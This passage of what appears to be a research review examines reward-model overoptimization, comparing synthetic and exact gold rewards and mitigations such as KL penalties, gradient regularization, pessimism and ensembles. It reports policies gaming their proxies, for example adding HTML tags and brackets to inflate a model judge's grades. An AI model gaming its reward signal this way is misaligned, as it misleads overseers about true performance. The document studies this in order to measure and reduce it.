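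If errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed but the gold score is not, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their average gold score is no better than the initial policy's.

Such a policy produces a very small share of responses with enormous errors and otherwise behaves as before. Suppose P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, and the gold score is roughly constant. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their share to 1% adds about 15 points to the proxy score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share of errors above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If P(X > x) were e⁻ˣ instead, raising the share of errors above 1,000 to 1% would add 10 points, with a KL divergence of 9.9 nats.

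The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow as the KL penalty weakens. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Starling model were close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that raised the score enough to justify the added divergence, since using the best result 1% of the time would add 0.026 points to the score and 13.35 nats to the divergence.

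Kwa and colleagues prove that the gold score grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks if the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of an unbounded gold score. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, even though public reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of the gold score and that the responses with the largest errors were also worse.

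### What changes when the gold is right or wrong

The extreme case can still occur with a binary gold, because the proxy's errors can be unbounded and heavy-tailed, but it can't occur if the proxy's scores are bounded. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier gives a probability between 0 and 1, and accuracy still rose and then fell, so ordinary overoptimization doesn't require heavy tails.

A binary gold limits the damage at very small distances. Pinsker's inequality implies that accuracy can change by at most √(KL/2), which is about one percentage point at 0.0003 nats. Accuracy can still collapse at moderate distances, because wrong solutions are usually common. A policy that starts at 40% accuracy can fall to zero by moving log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, much less than the 1.40 nats of best-of-10.

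Accuracy also can't grow without limit, so the result for light-tailed errors needs restating. Suppose the gold is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy resamples until the proxy score exceeds a threshold t. If the errors are independent of correctness, then

accuracy = p·P(X > t − 1) / [p·P(X > t − 1) + (1 − p)·P(X > t)].

With p = 40%, the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome:

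| Distribution of the errors | Accuracy at 2 nats | Accuracy at 7 nats | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x⁻³ | 74% | 47% | 40% |

In the exponential case, accuracy never approaches 100%, even though the tails are light. With the power law, accuracy rises and then falls back to where it started. Accuracy never falls below 40% in any of the three cases, because a correct solution always has a one-point advantage. The same holds for best-of-n, which is equivalent to a random threshold. So if accuracy falls below its starting point, the proxy's errors must depend on correctness, as they do with the friendly decoys in the earlier example.

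### A bound on the loss without KL divergence

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-n, the gentler selection rule described earlier, in which a larger λ gives the proxy score more influence. They assume that gold and proxy scores both lie between 0 and R. The divergence is then at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λR))],

which never exceeds λR. With λ = 1 and R = 1, soft best-of-n stays within one nat for any n.

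They also bound the regret, the difference between the best possible gold score and the one that selection achieves. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound is

E·(√C_proxy + √C_gold) + 2R·√(½·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)).

E is the proxy's largest error on any response. C_proxy is 1 divided by the initial probability of the responses with the highest proxy score, and C_gold is the same quantity for the gold score. As n grows, the second term vanishes and the KL divergence approaches log C_proxy. How much true reward can be lost at a given KL divergence therefore depends on E, and none is lost if the proxy has no errors.

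With a binary gold, C_gold is just 1/p for a problem with initial accuracy p, but the bound is nearly useless. If the proxy is also a checker and wrongly passes a single program, E is 1 and the bound is at least 2, although accuracy can't be more than 1 below its best value. The bound is little better for a reward model scaled to between 0 and 1. If the response it scores highest has an initial probability of one in a million, √C_proxy is 1,000, and the bound is informative only if no error exceeds about 0.001.

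Soft selection replaces the largest error in the bound with a weighted average of the squared errors, but it also adds a term, log(C_gold)/λ. Aminian and colleagues show when the resulting upper bound is smaller than the one for ordinary best-of-n, though a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller loss. In their experiment, the gold score fell at large n when the proxy was a weak reward model, and soft selection reduced the fall. The gold scores came from a model judge, so the experiment doesn't test the argument on exact gold.

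### Different search methods at the same distance

Even without proxy errors, equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward possible at each divergence and compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with that limit, on summarization and on safe replies to harmful prompts. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit up to n = 10,000. The best PPO and GRPO runs from a wide search over settings reached only a fraction of the possible gain. These scores are on the reward the methods were optimizing, so they show how much reward each method gains at a given divergence but don't measure overoptimization.

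When the proxy is a checker, best-of-n reaches its accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. It changes only the share of correct solutions, so the second bracket in the earlier equation is zero. Reinforcement learning with the same checker can reach the same accuracy but diverge by many more nats because it also changes the length and format of solutions.

An example with proxy errors comes from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A policy has five possible outputs:

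| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi compares three search methods: standard best-of-n, tilting and conditioning. Tilting represents ideal reinforcement learning. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × proxy score), which gives the highest possible proxy score at each KL divergence. Conditioning represents a change of prompt and can only shift probability from output a toward output e or back.

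Wahi follows each method over a range of settings. Comparing all three at the same divergence is more direct. The table also includes an exact gold in which only output c is correct.

| Method | Proxy A, 1.21 nats: true reward | Proxy A: accuracy | Proxy B, 0.165 nats: true reward | Proxy B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy (0 nats) | 0.309 | 16% | 0.309 | 16% |
| Best-of-n (n = 9 for A, 2 for B) | 0.678 | 56% | 0.179 | 13% |
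| Tilting | 0.666 | 55% | 0.217 | 19% |
| Conditioning | 0.603 | 47% | 0.135 | 4% |

With proxy A, all three methods roughly double the true reward. With proxy B, they lower it after moving only about a seventh as far from the initial policy, because the output that B overrates is already common. Best-of-n does best with A but not with B. Tilting against proxy B lowers the true reward but raises accuracy for the same policy, because it moves probability away from b, which has a true reward of 0.50 but counts as wrong under the exact gold.

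### Where a distance in nats can be reused

Within best-of-n, equal KL divergence means equal selection pressure with either gold, as long as the formula is accurate, because n and the divergence then determine each other. Overoptimization can still differ at the same divergence, since gold reward can peak later with a better proxy. Within one reinforcement learning setup, KL divergence can indicate where gold reward peaks for a particular proxy and gold, as it did for Gao and colleagues, provided that response length and format change in much the same way from run to run.

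Across optimizers, KL divergence only limits how much accuracy can change. Changing accuracy by a given amount requires at least the divergence in the first bracket, whichever method is used, and no method can change accuracy by more than √(KL/2). These limits don't determine which method will do better at a given KL divergence, or whether a method will raise or lower accuracy.

The limits on accuracy apply to any task with exact gold, but a KL divergence that is safe for summaries may not be safe for mathematics. A developer who changes the task, the proxy or the gold has to find the point where true reward starts to fall again. With exact gold, the developer can also report how much of the divergence was needed for the change in accuracy, which separates useful movement from changes in style.

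## Whether the two designs rank mitigation methods alike

A developer choosing between two mitigation methods mainly needs to know which one does better. A synthetic-gold experiment could show this for a task with exact gold, even if the two curves peak in different places, as long as both designs rank the methods the same way. Few researchers have run the same methods under both designs. Ackermann and colleagues tested the KL penalty and a method of their own this way. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, did the same on a smaller scale for a new way of selecting responses.

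### Two alternatives to a fixed KL penalty

An ordinary KL penalty applies whether or not the proxy is still accurate where the policy ends up. Ackermann and colleagues tested two alternatives.

One is reference resets, a method from earlier work on training models to reason. Every 200 updates or so, the experimenter replaces the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy, which then pays only for the distance it has moved since the last reset. If every stage of training reached its optimum, the policy after k stages would be

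π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β).

In theory, training in k stages with a penalty of β has the same optimum as training in a single stage with a penalty of β/k, so five stages are equivalent to using a fifth of the penalty from the start.

The other is gradient regularization. The gradient is the list of slopes of the average proxy score with respect to the policy's parameters. Training maximizes

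average proxy score − γ · (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the extra term. This favors flat maxima, where a small change in the parameters barely affects the proxy score, over sharp ones. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one set of runs this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the responses took 7.4 seconds.

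Ackermann and colleagues argue that the proxy is likely to be wrong at sharp maxima. Suppose true quality changes gradually, so that two responses a short distance δ apart differ by at most L·δ in true reward. If their proxy scores differ by more than K, and K is larger than L·δ, the proxy exaggerates the difference. When a share P of the policy's pairs are like this, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

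2 · [σ(K) − σ(L·δ)]² · P, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This argument suits a gold reward model better than an answer checker. Changing the final answer to Beth's problem from 6 to 1.5 alters only a few characters but lowers the gold score from 1 to 0. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they think the assumption is reasonable if distance measures meaning instead of wording. Their proof also treats responses as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete. From the theory alone, one might expect gradient regularization to do worse under exact gold.

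### Results with a model as gold

The first experiment used the Reddit summaries, with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold model. The score was the share of a policy's summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summaries.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed KL penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
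| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did clearly better for three of the four policies. A weaker fixed penalty did not match them, although the two are equivalent in theory. With the smaller Pythia model, a penalty of 0.06 without resets and one of 0.3 with resets reached similar proxy scores, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Lowering the penalty in steps helped, but less than resetting the reference did. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatter maxima, since late in each stage the proxy became more accurate as the gradient shrank.

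The second experiment used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled the pairs that trained the proxy and later compared each policy's responses with reference responses. The researchers searched for the best strength of each method and stopped each run according to its win rate during training. The results therefore compare the methods near their best and don't measure how much each policy would have worsened with more training.

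The 0.5-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 12.8% both before training and after training without regularization. Its win rate was 16.9% with the KL penalty, 17.4% with resets and 18.5% with gradient regularization. The 3-billion-parameter policy started at 26.3% and reached 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with the KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

The researchers ran the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, including training a new initial policy and a new proxy:

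| Run | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

Results varied far more between runs than between methods, but gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every run, by an average of 2.2 points. It also beat resets by an average of 2.0 points, but the difference ranged from 6.0 points ahead to 2.2 behind, so these runs don't show which of the two is better.

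The summarization task seems to give a different order. In runs that tested details of gradient regularization on the smaller Pythia model, the method's best result was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the fixed KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. Each of these was a single run, and the training settings may not match those of the main comparison. Still, whether the KL penalty or gradient regularization does better may depend on the task, even when a model supplies the gold for both tasks.

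### The same methods with an answer checker as gold

Ackermann and colleagues then trained policies on GSM8K and measured the share of test problems the policies answered correctly. They used two proxies. The first was a set of rules that gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. The second kept the format rules but used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge correctness. This model was given the problem, the known answer and the policy's solution, and graded the solution from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the grade to a maximum of 2 points.

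| Task and proxy | Policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| GSM8K, rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
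| GSM8K, model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| GSM8K, model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The AlpacaFarm rows give win rates and the GSM8K rows give accuracy. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

Gradient regularization ranks first in every row, even though its theory is in doubt under exact gold. The KL penalty ranks second on AlpacaFarm and with the model judge, but last with the rules.

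Under these rules, a solution can earn every format point and still be correct, so the highest-scoring solutions are also correct. Moving away from the initial policy is therefore mostly an improvement, and penalizing it prevents little harm and slows learning.

The penalty for becoming more accurate is small in itself. By the formula in the previous section, raising accuracy from 3.0% to 52.1% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.15 nats. At the researchers' β of 0.05, that reduces the reward by about 0.06 points, while the extra correct answers add about 1 point. The penalty probably holds the policy back because it also applies to changes in format, wording and length, which can add many more nats.

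With the judge, incorrect solutions can also get the highest scores. The unregularized 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to add brackets and new HTML tags that raised its grades, and its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended far less accurate than it started. The initial policy rarely writes such tags, so the KL penalty penalizes them heavily. These runs also resemble AlpacaFarm more closely, because a model supplies the main part of the proxy in both. This makes them the fairer comparison between the two kinds of gold, and under both kinds gradient regularization ranks first, the KL penalty second and no regularization last.

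Part of that order is uncertain. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the judge, the KL penalty leads no regularization by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, and gradient regularization leads the KL penalty by 16.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. For the larger policy, the KL penalty leads no regularization by 53.6 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even though each result comes from a single run. With the rules, the KL penalty is clearly last for the smaller policy, but only half a point separates it from no regularization for the larger one.

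The choice of β may also have worsened the KL penalty's results. Ackermann and colleagues tuned it on AlpacaFarm but not on GSM8K. Suppose the initial policy uses some formatting trick in one response per million, and the trick earns 2 undeserved points from the judge. Using it every time would add 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which at a β of 0.05 means a penalty of only 0.69 points. The policy would still gain from the trick until β reached about 0.145. But with the rules, a smaller β might have reduced accuracy less. The researchers didn't tune γ on GSM8K either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for no regularization. Gradient regularization did better with the higher one. They report no such search for the KL penalty.

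In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH with a rule-based reward. They did not test the KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without regularization and to 57.6% with gradient regularization. They also grouped the problems by the initial policy's accuracy on similar ones. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% after 250 updates to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, both groups improved over the same period. Ackermann and colleagues see the decline on the hardest group as a form of reward hacking in which the policy concentrates on easy problems. Unstable training could also explain it, since one of Arunkumar and colleagues' policies collapsed even with an exact reward.

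### A more cautious way to select responses

Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism as an alternative to best-of-n. The method chooses at random among high-scoring responses and limits how often it can return a rare one.

1. The policy writes n responses, and the proxy gives each a score r.
2. A program gives each response the weight max{(r − λ)/β, 0}. It sets the cutoff λ so that the average weight is 1.
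3. The program goes through the responses in turn and accepts each with probability weight/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/β and R_max is the highest possible score. It returns the first response that it accepts.

In the experiments, the program fell back on best-of-n if it accepted none.

Suppose the five solutions in the earlier pool have proxy scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and only the third and fourth are right. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. If the policy writes all five equally often, the method returns a right solution half the time. Best-of-n with a large n almost always returns the last solution, which is wrong.

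M also limits how many times more often a response can appear than under the initial policy. If the highest possible score is 1, M is 3 in this example. With the same M, a decoy that makes up one solution in 1,000 would be the final choice at most three times in 1,000, however large n became.

The weights maximize the average proxy score minus β times the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the initial policy's responses. A KL penalty would weight each response by exp(r/β), which grows much faster with the score. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, rejection sampling from that distribution takes on the order of exp(20), or 485 million, responses, while Pessimism needs on the order of 20, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

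Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses to each prompt from several policies and scored them with four off-the-shelf reward models. They resampled from this pool 50 times for each result. The tasks were GSM8K, 512 MATH problems, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Correct answers had a gold score of 1 and wrong answers had a gold score of 0.

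Their comparison gave best-of-n all 8,192 samples and gave pessimism its best β. These are the results on GSM8K for two policies, as percentage changes from each policy's initial accuracy, with standard errors:

| Proxy | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 0.87 ± 0.94 | −12.10 ± 1.96 | 4.15 ± 1.77 |
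| Gemma-based, 2 billion | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 22.46 ± 2.08 | 25.41 ± 1.87 |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 58.31 ± 1.86 | 57.30 ± 1.77 |
| ArmoRM | 13.12 ± 0.96 | 12.44 ± 0.88 | 63.69 ± 1.76 | 53.19 ± 1.77 |

With the weakest proxy, best-of-n made both policies less accurate than at the start, and pessimism prevented this. With the strongest proxy, best-of-n did slightly better than pessimism for Phi-3-Mini and much better for Mistral-7B. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on the proxy, even when the gold stays the same.

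Huang and colleagues report 44 such comparisons across four policies. Pessimism did better in 28 and best-of-n in 15, with one tie. Only six gaps exceed twice their standard error, assuming the two methods' errors are independent. Pessimism did better in five of those, all with the OpenAssistant proxy, and best-of-n did better in the sixth, with ArmoRM and Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

Scores on one GSM8K problem suggest why pessimism can reduce accuracy. Among the solutions from a Gemma policy, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct one, so best-of-n with enough samples would always be right. Pessimism would still sometimes return a lower-scoring solution, which could be wrong.

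The fixed sample size also favors pessimism, because best-of-n with the weak proxy was already past its peak at that size. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen, and HedgeTune is designed to choose n well.

### Why the type of gold might change the order

Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the many near-ties. Suppose a target policy π* gets more true reward than the initial policy. The ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) is how many times more likely a response is under the target. Let C be the average of this ratio over the target's responses, C_max its largest value, and ε² the proxy's mean squared error on the initial policy's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the methods are guaranteed to fall short of the target's true reward by no more than

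pessimism with the best β: √(C·ε²)

best-of-n with the best n: (C·ε²)^(1/3), or √(C_max·ε²) if that is smaller.

No selection method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C·ε²). With C = 10 and ε² = 0.00001, the bound on the shortfall is 0.01 for pessimism and 0.046 for best-of-n, unless C_max is small enough to lower the best-of-n bound.

With a binary gold, the natural target is the initial policy restricted to correct solutions. If a share p of the initial policy's solutions is correct, the target makes each correct solution 1/p times as likely. C and C_max then both equal 1/p, and the two guarantees are nearly the same. A graded gold can favor a few excellent responses much more strongly than good ones, which makes C_max far larger than C. Huang and colleagues expect a similar gap if the gold for mathematics also measures whether the proof is correct.

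In theory, then, the two designs could rank mitigation methods differently. Pessimism could have an advantage over even a well-tuned best-of-n under synthetic gold, while the two should perform about equally under exact gold. But the bounds are for the worst case, so they don't determine which method will do better on a typical task.

The researchers also ran a small test with a model as gold. GPT-4o-mini compared the selected responses with others from the initial policy on 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions. The results broadly resembled those on the other tasks, but with only five resamples per prompt, they were too noisy to separate the methods or to confirm or refute the predicted disagreement.

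### Ensembles of proxies

An ensemble combines the scores of several proxies, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of doing so:

- mean optimization, which averages the scores;
- worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest score;
- uncertainty-weighted optimization, which subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean.

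Suppose five proxies score two summaries. The first summary gets 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 3.0, and the second gets 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The first has a higher mean (0.8 to 0.7) because of one extreme score. The second has a higher minimum (0.6 to 0.1) and a higher uncertainty-weighted score (0.70 to 0.19 with λ = 0.5).

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same labels from their 7-billion-parameter gold. They varied only the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data. For proxies with 44 million parameters, they compared the gold score each ensemble reached at the end of best-of-n with the average score from using each proxy alone. The ensembles improved the score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, mean optimization still overoptimized, while the gold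 score under the other two ensemble methods did not start to fall up to n = 12,500.

Under PPO, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with little loss in the gold score. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Disagreement within the ensemble also grew much less when the objective penalized it. With noisy labels, the variance rose by about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimization, but to 2.5 times its starting value under mean optimization. An ensemble of four proxies gave most of the benefit.

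Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They tested ensembles in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses. Optimizing against one reward model did not reliably improve scores from another trained on the same data. Ensembles did better than single models, and they generalized best when each member came from a separate pretraining run. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, helped less. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because every member made similar errors.

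A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If k proxies each have an error of variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation c, the error of their average has variance

s² · [c + (1 − c)/k].

With five proxies whose errors are independent, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 60%, and adding more proxies can't bring it below 50%.

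Ensembles may look better with gold-trained proxies, because off-the-shelf proxies can have training targets that all differ from the gold in the same way. If five reward models all learned from people who favored friendly solutions to Beth's problem, all five may overrate the friendly decoy, and even their lowest score will be too high. The two designs often use different kinds of proxy, so a change in how ensembles rank could come from the proxies rather than the gold.

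Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one model with several output layers, ensembles that train only a small set of added parameters for each member, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several reward models. None of the ensemble experiments above used an answer checker as gold, so they can't show where ensembles would rank on mathematics or code.

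### How many rankings can be compared

The table covers the methods described here and some from earlier sections. "No result" means the listed studies did not test the method under that kind of gold.

| Method | Synthetic gold | Exact gold |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Better than no penalty for Ackermann and colleagues on AlpacaFarm; no measurable gain at a given divergence for Gao and colleagues | Worse than no penalty with rules as the proxy for the smaller policy, better with a model judge for the larger one |
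| Reference resets | Better than a fixed penalty for three of four policies on summaries; about level with it on AlpacaFarm | No result |
| Gradient regularization | Best on AlpacaFarm for two of three policy sizes, level with resets for the third; possibly worse than the KL penalty on summaries | Best on GSM8K with both proxies |
| Pessimism | Too noisy to separate from best-of-n | Better than best-of-n with the weakest proxy, otherwise mostly level |
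| Mean of an ensemble | Better than a single proxy for Coste and colleagues, but still overoptimizes with noisy labels | No result |
| Lowest or uncertainty-weighted ensemble score | No turnover under best-of-n | No result |
| Soft best-of-n | Smaller fall at large n for Aminian and colleagues | No result |
| Vote among top-ranked solutions | No result | More accurate than taking the top one for Cobbe and colleagues |

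Only the KL penalty, gradient regularization and pessimism have results under both designs, and pessimism's results with a model as gold were too noisy to use. The only ranking we can compare is therefore that of gradient regularization, the KL penalty and no regularization. Kim and colleagues' thirteen proxies rank almost identically under both kinds of gold, but that is a ranking of proxies, not of methods for using a given proxy more safely.

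The evidence is strongest that gradient regularization outperforms the KL penalty. Its lead exceeds the variation between runs on GSM8K and appears in all three AlpacaFarm runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It is less certain that the KL penalty outperforms no regularization. With the model judge, that lead is clear only for the larger policy, and Ackermann and colleagues report no error estimate for it on AlpacaFarm. The apparent reversal on summaries also makes the ranking hard to generalize, because a future disagreement between synthetic and exact gold could come from the task alone.

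## Errors introduced by using a reward model as gold

A gold reward model is a neural network trained on examples, so it makes its own mistakes. Some of these hide overoptimization, while others can lower the gold score even though no reader would notice the responses getting worse.

### Mistakes that the proxy and the gold share

Gao and colleagues warn that results from their synthetic setting might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. This correlation is a problem when it comes from two models making the same mistake, such as overrating long summaries, but not when it comes from both tracking true quality.

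Write T for a response's true quality, S for the error that the proxy and the gold share, and E and N for the errors that each makes alone:

proxy = T + S + E

gold = T + S + N

Suppose all four are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 for T and 0.5 each for S and E. The proxy's variance is then 2. A response that scores one point above average on the proxy is above average by

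(1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 points on the gold, but only 1 / 2 = 0.5 points in true quality.

The experimenter therefore measures a shortfall of 0.25 points for each point of proxy gain, half the real shortfall of 0.5. More prompts would average out N but leave the measured gain at 0.75 points.

Shared error can also reverse a comparison between proxies. Suppose a second proxy has no shared error but more error of its own, with a variance of 0.8. With either proxy, best-of-10 selects a response that scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above that proxy's mean.

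| Proxy used for best-of-10 | Gain in gold score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the gold's error | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| Doesn't share it | 1.15 | 1.15 |

On the gold, the first proxy looks about 40% better, although it selects slightly worse responses.

One source of shared error is the base model, the pretrained language model that developers turn into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The reward models' values differed systematically depending on their base model. Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to text. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases while controlling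 for the source and amount of preference data. Two reward models with the same base may therefore share errors even if they were trained on different people's preferences.

An experimenter can check for shared error by rescoring the selected responses with a second gold reward model that has a different base model and different training data. In the example, if the second gold lacked S, its score would rise by only 0.5 points for each point of proxy gain, and the difference from 0.75 would expose the error. If it also contained S, its score would rise by 0.75 and the error would go undetected. Agreement between two reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are free of shared error, and human raters are a better check on open-ended tasks.

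### Labels without human disagreement

Human annotators typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues, while a gold reward model always picks the same winner from a pair. Its consistent labels should train a better proxy than human labels would. The gold score then peaks later and higher, so the experiment understates overoptimization.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested how much this matters by comparing three sources of preference labels: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators. The pool used several language models and prompts, and the researchers reversed a quarter of its labels at random. They trained a proxy on each source's labels and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on its own best-of-n responses.

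With human labels and with the noisy pool, the win rate against a reference model rose and then fell. With the single GPT-4 prompt, it didn't fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. In the experiment with human labels and human raters, PPO did better, with a win rate of 55.1% compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024.

The single GPT-4 prompt's labels were too consistent. Dubois and colleagues found that a new label differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time for the GPT-4 prompt, 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool. The usual test of a judge would not have exposed this problem, because the GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often than the noisy pool did.

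The experiment changed the evaluator along with the labels, since GPT-4 also scored the policies trained on its own preferences. This change in scoring may partly explain why scores did not fall. However, a further test suggests that noise contributes to overoptimization, which was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the reversed labels and seemed to occur with reversed labels alone.

Reversing labels at a fixed rate is a crude imitation of human disagreement, because it treats obvious and close comparisons alike. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes the error rate depend on the difference between the two gold scores. The probability of a correct label follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the absolute difference multiplied by β, which represents the annotator's ability. Labels are random when β is 0 and approach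 perfect accuracy as β grows. Suppose the signed differences are normally distributed and β is set so that 75% of all labels are correct. The annotator is then right 54% of the time when the scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation and 97% of the time when they differ by two. Fixed-rate noise gives 75% in both cases. It mislabels many obvious pairs that people would get right, so it may exaggerate overoptimization.

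An experimenter can choose between these kinds of noise by asking several people to label the same pairs and checking how their disagreement changes with the gold score difference. Repeating the main experiment with clean and noisy labels shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of noise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did this for BSPO, the regularization method it introduces. Adding 15% label noise lowered every method's gold score, but BSPO still did better than the baselines.

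### Proxies from the gold's own family

Gao and colleagues built their gold reward model and all their proxies on the GPT-3 architecture. A proxy that starts from the same kind of pretrained model as the gold may already represent many of the features that the gold's scores depend on. It could then learn to predict those scores from fewer labels than it would need to predict human judgment, and the experiment would overstate how accurate and robust proxies are.

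Making the gold much larger than the proxy, as Coste and colleagues did, addresses only part of this. A small proxy can't copy everything a large gold has learned, but it can still inherit the same preferences from pretraining. They also built the gold on LLaMA and the proxies on Pythia, a family of open models from another developer. Gold scores still rose and then fell, so this pattern doesn't require a shared family. But they had no LLaMA-based proxies for comparison, so their results can't show how much a shared family would have delayed the fall.

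Measuring the effect of a proxy and gold sharing a model family would take at least two golds and two families of proxies, in all four combinations. If Llama-based proxies peaked later under a Llama-based gold and Gemma-based proxies under a Gemma-based gold, the shared family would be the likely cause. If one family were better at learning preferences, its proxies would peak later under both golds.

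### Responses unlike the gold's training data

The gold reward model was trained on ordinary responses, but optimization produces unusual ones. At a high KL divergence, these responses may be as far from the gold model's training data as they are from the proxy's. If so, the gold model is least reliable in the part of the curve where a turnover should appear.

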